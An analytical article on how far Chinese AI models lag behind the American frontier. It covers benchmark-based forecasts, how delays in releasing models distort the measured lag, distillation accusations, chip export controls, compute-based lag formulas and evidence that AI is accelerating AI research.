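The lag at release is the time China took to match an earlier American model. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will take to match today's best American model. A claim such as David Sacks's, that America leads by six to nine months, could refer to either measure, and the two can differ by a factor of two.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated both a backward-looking and a forward-looking gap in July 2026. The backward-looking gap put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, or 6.1 months behind the fitted American trend. For the forward-looking gap, the analysis extended the trends of Chinese models to estimate when Chinese developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so the analysis converted a result from Anthropic's own version of the index.

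| Trend | Expected date of a match | Months after April 7, 2026 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese frontier | March 7, 2027 | 11 | December 28, 2026 – June 18, 2027 |
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | November 7, 2026 – February 22, 2027 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | October 24, 2026 – April 21, 2027 |

The forward-looking gap is so much longer because it includes Mythos Preview, which the backward-looking lag leaves out since Kimi K3 hadn't reached its level. When Kimi K3 came out, Mythos Preview was already 100 days old, and Kimi K3's preliminary score was 5.5 points lower. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, gaining 5.5 points would take roughly another 145 days, for a total of 245 days, or about eight months.

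The forecasts are less certain than the intervals suggest. China reaches a level as soon as its fastest company does, so the March date is inconsistent with the two December dates. The intervals are also calculated as if Mythos Preview's score were exactly 161, although the analysis gives a range of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, the forecast date would be two and a half months earlier if the score were 158, and more than four months later if it were 166.

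An index that leaves out restricted models can also underestimate how fast the leader is improving. Anthropic gains 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

### How forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast comes from an exchange on X in mid-June 2026, while Fable 5 was switched off. *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expected a Chinese rival to Fable 5 "probably" in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

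Both forecasts were close to the historical average. China had taken 208 days on average to match the American records of 2025, and 208 days after Fable 5's release is January 3, 2027, just inside the quarter Musk had forecast.

By Artificial Analysis' measures, Tang was right. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index in October, compared with 50 for Fable 5, and it also beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index. The same company makes both indexes, so the second result is not independent confirmation. No Chinese model had matched Fable 5 in Epoch AI's September scores, but those scores are older than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tang's own company had not matched Fable 5, since its GLM-5.3 scored 45 on the Intelligence Index.

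The date forecast for Moonshot was slightly too late, if Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview. Moonshot passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index at least seven weeks before the expected date and a few days before the forecast interval began. The forecast was for the ECI, though, so the comparison is rough.

Musk's and Tang's predictions and the Moonshot forecast all had a fixed target, a model that already existed. Predicting when China will match the best model at the time is much harder, because the target keeps moving. Doubleword's half-joking forecast of this kind, for December 3, was wrong. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended another trend and projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. That now looks unlikely, because Claude Fable 5.2 has since opened an 18-point lead over Moonshot's best model.

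### Unreleased Chinese models

Chinese developers may also have better models than the ones they have released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "quite possible" that China has very good private models and said Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He gave no example of such a model. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

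The public record suggests that Chinese companies hold models back only briefly. Alibaba published a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024, more than three months before the finished version. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. Z.ai, whose share price reacts to public rankings, has a financial reason to release a strong model quickly. According to the July analysis, American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the real gap.

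Frequent releases are weak evidence that a company releases its models soon after building them. A company that tests each model for four months can still release a new one every two months if it tests several at once.

### How holding back changes the public lag

The holding time is the period between a developer's first having a model and releasing it. If the true lag is the delay between the dates when American and Chinese developers first have equally capable models, then

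public lag = true lag + Chinese holding time − American holding time

Suppose the true lag is always seven months and Chinese companies hold their models for one month. If American companies start to hold theirs for four months instead of two, the public lag falls by two months:

| | True lag | Chinese holding time | American holding time | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 months | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
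| After | 7 months | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |

China would seem to be catching up even though nothing had changed in either country's laboratories. The lag would fall by as much as it did between CAISI's two estimates, from eight months to six. If American companies later went back to waiting two months before releasing their models, the public lag would grow again.

The score gap would change first. At the usual 14 ECI points a year, two extra months without an American release would reduce it by a little over 2 points. The lag at release would change only when China matched the first delayed American model, which in this example happens four months after that model's release.

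Because of this delay, the restrictions on Mythos Preview and its successors can't explain why China's lag at release on the ECI fell from 236 days in March 2026 to 133 days in July. Those lags start from OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which both came before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is more likely to be affected. The 64-day lag at its release is counted from September 1, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* presumed in July that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1 and that OpenAI had finished GPT-6. Its only evidence was that the companies' uncertain legal position gave them a reason to delay release. But if Fable 5.1 existed by the end of July, Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than three months behind it, rather than about two. Some of the autumn's widening of the gap in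 points could then be due to American companies releasing models they had finished earlier.

American companies may start holding models longer before releasing them. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep more models to themselves as those models become useful for AI research, since a release would give competitors the same tool. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this, partly because AI could then advance faster than society's understanding of it.

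There is little evidence on whether holding times have already grown. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic released that model in June 2024 and an improved version in October, so it waited two to five months if Amodei meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 105 days after its staff first used an early version of Mythos Preview. Those three and a half months or so fall within the two-to-five-month range, but they are counted from first internal use, while that range is counted from training.

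## What causes the lag and whether it will last

The lag exists because Chinese developers reach the same abilities later, though release dates affect how long it looks. Any forecast depends on why they are later. If they copy American companies, they should stay about the same number of months behind however fast those companies move. If they are short of chips, the lag should depend on their chip supply. If American companies now use AI to speed up their own research, the past two years may be a poor guide to the next two.

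### Copying

Nobody can copy a method before someone else has shown that it works. The copier then needs time to work out the details, train a model and release it. If these steps always take a time τ, then

follower's score at time t = leader's score at time t − τ

If a developer copies the leader after a delay τ, faster progress by the leader widens the gap in points but leaves the lag in months the same. A developer that only copied would also never take the lead.

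The arrival of reasoning models fits this pattern. Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 to these models, which brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI published little about how o1 worked, but DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI did, and later released R1 with a paper describing the method. The Chinese frontier has since risen nearly as fast as the American one. If it had risen only at the pace American developers kept before April 2024, about 8 points a year, China would have fallen another five months behind every year.

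Copying explains the similar speeds better than it explains the individual lags, which vary widely. R1 came out less than seven weeks after the full o1, but China took 286 days to match o3. Ten weeks is also very little time to build a reasoning model from scratch, and DeepSeek had probably been working on similar ideas already.

A more direct kind of copying is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models on a large scale to develop Kimi K3, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. In September,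 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation and attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

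Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both sides could be partly right, since a developer that designs a new architecture can still use distillation in a later stage of training.

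The number of suspected exchanges gives a rough idea of how much distillation can contribute. If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the 200 million exchanges by several companies would total 0.4 trillion tokens. That is less than 3 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model. It is too little to give a model its general knowledge, which comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but it is plenty for post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on particular kinds of task.

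Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to slow the updates Chinese companies release between flagship models, and limits on computing power to slow the flagships themselves.

The accusations are weaker evidence than what happened after American companies strengthened their safeguards. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters, in the report The Business Times carried, that the safeguards had slowed both companies. They said Z.ai had missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly for this reason, and Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These sources are anonymous, but a company is unlikely to look for new models to distill if it can do just as well without them.

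The safeguards' effect on the lag is harder to find. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, after Anthropic's September report, and the model still had one of the shortest lags on the Progress Index. But Moonshot may have collected its training data before the safeguards improved. If the safeguards keep working, the lag should grow once, by however long Chinese companies need to produce data of similar quality themselves, and then stay at the new level.

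American companies can also slow copying by publishing less. When METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic in the autumn, the company removed most of the key evidence from the public report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explains that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

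### Computing power

Chinese training runs have used much less computing power than American ones. The figures below for DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 are calculated from the model sizes and amounts of training text their developers published, assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token. The others are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Operations used in training |
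|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

GPT-5 took about 22 times as much computation as Kimi K2, and Grok 4 more than 160 times as much. To see what lag this should cause, suppose that both countries know the same methods and differ only in computing power. If the leader uses k times as much computation as the follower, and the leader's effective computation grows by a factor of m every year, then

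lag in years = ln k / ln m

Effective computation counts better methods as well as bigger training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that each year, leading training runs grow four- to fivefold and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these make m, the yearly growth factor in effective computation, roughly 13.5. With k = 22, the lag should be 14 months, or longer if American training runs grew more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate.

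The actual lag has been about half that or less. By the formula, a six-month lag corresponds to k ≈ 4, so Chinese developers have done about as well as if they had a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, even though their training runs were closer to a twentieth the size of OpenAI's. Something has made up for most of the shortage, possibly copying or efficient training. DeepSeek-V2, released 14 months after GPT-4, surpassed it on the ECI with a twentieth of the computation. General improvement in methods over that time would have reduced the computation needed only three- or fourfold.

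The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much new restrictions would add to the lag. Halving a follower's computing power adds ln 2 / ln 13.5 of a year, or a little over three months. This is a one-time increase, and the lag keeps growing only if the follower's share of computing power keeps shrinking.

American export controls are meant to shrink that share, and the US government has changed them often:

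| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to export Nvidia's best chips, including the H100, to China. Nvidia designs a weaker version, the H800, for Chinese customers. |
| October 2023 | The rules now cover the H800 too. Nvidia designs the H20. |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20. |
| July 2025 | The US allows sales of the H20 again. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved customers in China. |
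| November 2026 | The US requires licences for large amounts of remote computing that data centres abroad provide to Chinese companies. |

The effect of these controls on the lag is difficult to measure. The first controls came before any of the models on the ECI, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Controls also take time to have an effect because companies keep using the chips they have. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China for about a year.

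The chip shortage has been most visible when companies run their models after training. In mid-2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slowdowns and usage limits at Chinese companies, and quoted Moonshot admitting that Kimi K2 was very slow. A year later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3, according to Asianet Newsable. A company with this problem loses customers and has fewer chips for experiments, but its benchmark scores don't fall.

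Kimi K3 may have depended heavily on American chips. Asianet Newsable cites a report by The Information that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell chips, and had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none had enough alone. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had also used such chips in Thailand. Kimi K3's lag of 133 days on the ECI was China's shortest in almost a year, but it is a poor basis for a forecast if Moonshot can no longer get chips like these.

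The November 2026 rule targets this kind of access. It applies to computing arrangements above the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times. A cluster of that size, running at a third of its top speed, would take about six months to train R1 and more than eight years to train GPT-5. Companies that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. VOA reports that the Commerce Department will decide case by case, so it isn't yet known how strict the rule will be in practice.

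Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that this six-month interval could stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that Chinese data centres couldn't make up the difference. The next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Another source said the new rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

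Both companies are trying to limit the damage. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says the new model performs like models three or four times as large. Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A delay at one company would also not necessarily delay China as a whole. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones.

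Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued in 2025 that total computing power, the quality of the chips times their number, is what matters, and that Huawei was stuck on an older manufacturing process. On paper, its best chip at the time was slightly worse than Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 × 10^15 operations a second at its lowest precision, compared with 35 × 10^15 for dense workloads on Nvidia's Rubin R200. Rubin can also move data to and from memory about five times as fast. Huawei would need between about five and 17 chips to replace one Rubin, depending on whether memory speed or computing speed limits the work.

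The difficulty is making that many chips. In the summer of 2026, buyers of large servers with Chinese chips were waiting up to six months for delivery. But Chinese chipmakers are growing fast. Their profits rose by 2,850 percent in the first half of the year, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. The article also mentions reports that a state-backed company would mass-produce the machines that print chips. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. If this works, the lag might grow for a year or two and then shrink again.

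### AI that speeds up AI research

Copying and chip shortages have affected the lag since 2023. AI that does a substantial part of AI research is new, and the best evidence for it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models.

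METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could well be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain.

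The pace of the whole industry matters more for China's lag than Anthropic's pace alone. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Some readers of METR's report doubt that AI was the cause. In a comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the rate at which OpenAI's models improved about doubled in 2024, with the first reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning models a year later than OpenAI, in which case there is no reason to expect another doubling. This would also mean that copying a method can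 take an American company longer than it took DeepSeek.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the same scores as a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier pace. The difference matters for China. A jump makes followers wait longer once, whereas a lasting increase in speed affects every later milestone.

OpenAI's evidence covers only pretraining. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' log-perplexity on OpenAI's own unpublished code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

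That number is weaker evidence about AI research than it seems. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The earlier pace was slow. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

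Capability indexes such as the ECI don't have the same sharp break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, which prediction scores don't capture.

Even if people did most of the work, a return to pretraining makes it harder for followers to keep up. In 2024 and 2025 American models improved mainly through post-training, which needs less computing power and is where distillation helps most. If progress now comes from pretraining, followers need the large training runs that the November rule makes harder. Copying would then make up for less of their shortage of computing power than it has so far.

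### When the leader doubles its speed

A simple calculation shows how a faster leader affects the lag. From March 2025 to March 2026, the record ECI score rose by about 15 points a year, from 144.63 to 158.55 in Epoch AI's table. Suppose a leader improving at this rate suddenly doubles it to 30 points a year when the follower is six months behind.

| Time since the leader doubled its speed | Follower copies with a fixed delay | Follower speeds up by half after six months | Follower keeps its old speed |
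|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 7.5 points | 6 months, 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 6 months, 15 points | 6 months, 15 points | 6 months, 15 points |
| 1 year | 6 months, 15 points | 7.5 months, 18.8 points | 9 months, 22.5 points |
| 2 years | 6 months, 15 points | 10.5 months, 26.3 points | 15 months, 37.5 points |

The gap in points doubles within six months whatever the follower does. The lag doesn't change at all in that time, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old speed. After that, the lag changes each year by

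1 − (follower's speed now / leader's speed when it was at the same level)

It grows only if the follower moves through a stretch of the scale more slowly than the leader did.

AI-driven research doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If a developer's speed depends only on the quality of its own best model, a Chinese company that matches Claude Fable 5 would get the same help from its model that Anthropic got, and would advance from there at the same pace. Both countries would accelerate and the gap in points would grow very large, but the lag would stay at six months.

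But a developer also needs chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments. If a chip shortage left Chinese companies with 80 percent of the speed that American companies had at the same level, they would need 15 months to match each year of American progress, and the lag would grow by three months for each of those years. Published ideas and distillation help a follower catch up by letting it skip some of the research.

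Up to July 2026, Chinese developers were advancing faster than American developers had over the same part of the scale. Kimi K3 came out 170 days after Kimi K2.5, while the first American models at those two levels, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, came out 210 days apart. The lag therefore shrank by 40 days, from 173 to 133.

The next range of scores will be harder for Chinese developers to cover without falling further behind. The American record rose from about 162 points in April 2026 to 174 in November, or roughly 22 points a year. If Chinese developers cover the same range at 13 points a year, their average since late 2024, the lag will grow by about five months a year. If they match the nearly 20 points a year between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, it will grow by one or two months a year.

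### Forecasts

Chan told VOA that the performance gap between Chinese and leading American models would widen in the near term because of the limits on distillation and overseas computing. Chan thinks the switch to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to such restrictions in the longer run. The forecast is about performance rather than months of lag, so faster American progress alone could make it come true.

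Tom's Hardware gave no calculation for its forecast of a lag of up to nine months, but the figure is plausible. The formula above implies that a developer six months behind would fall about nine months behind if it lost half its computing power.

The release schedule for Kimi K4 gives a similar estimate of the lag. Kimi K3 had 157.3 points on the ECI in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Moonshot's pace at 13.8 points a year. At that pace, Kimi K4 would have about 171 points if it were released in mid-2027. The American frontier passed that level in the autumn of 2026, so Kimi K4 would be eight to ten months behind at release. If Moonshot instead kept up the faster pace of early 2026, and the American frontier continued to gain 22 points a year, Kimi K4 would be six or seven months behind. Either lag would be longer than Kimi K3's, which was a little over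 four months.

These calculations depend on Moonshot. They would overstate China's lag if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai released a better model first, or if the Commerce Department granted most of the licences. They would understate it if AI research tools sped up American companies again, which METR thinks is possible. METR found no obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

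Triolo gives no figure for the lag but calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs reliably, at close to the performance leading Western developers get. Chan's test would be the first leading Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips.
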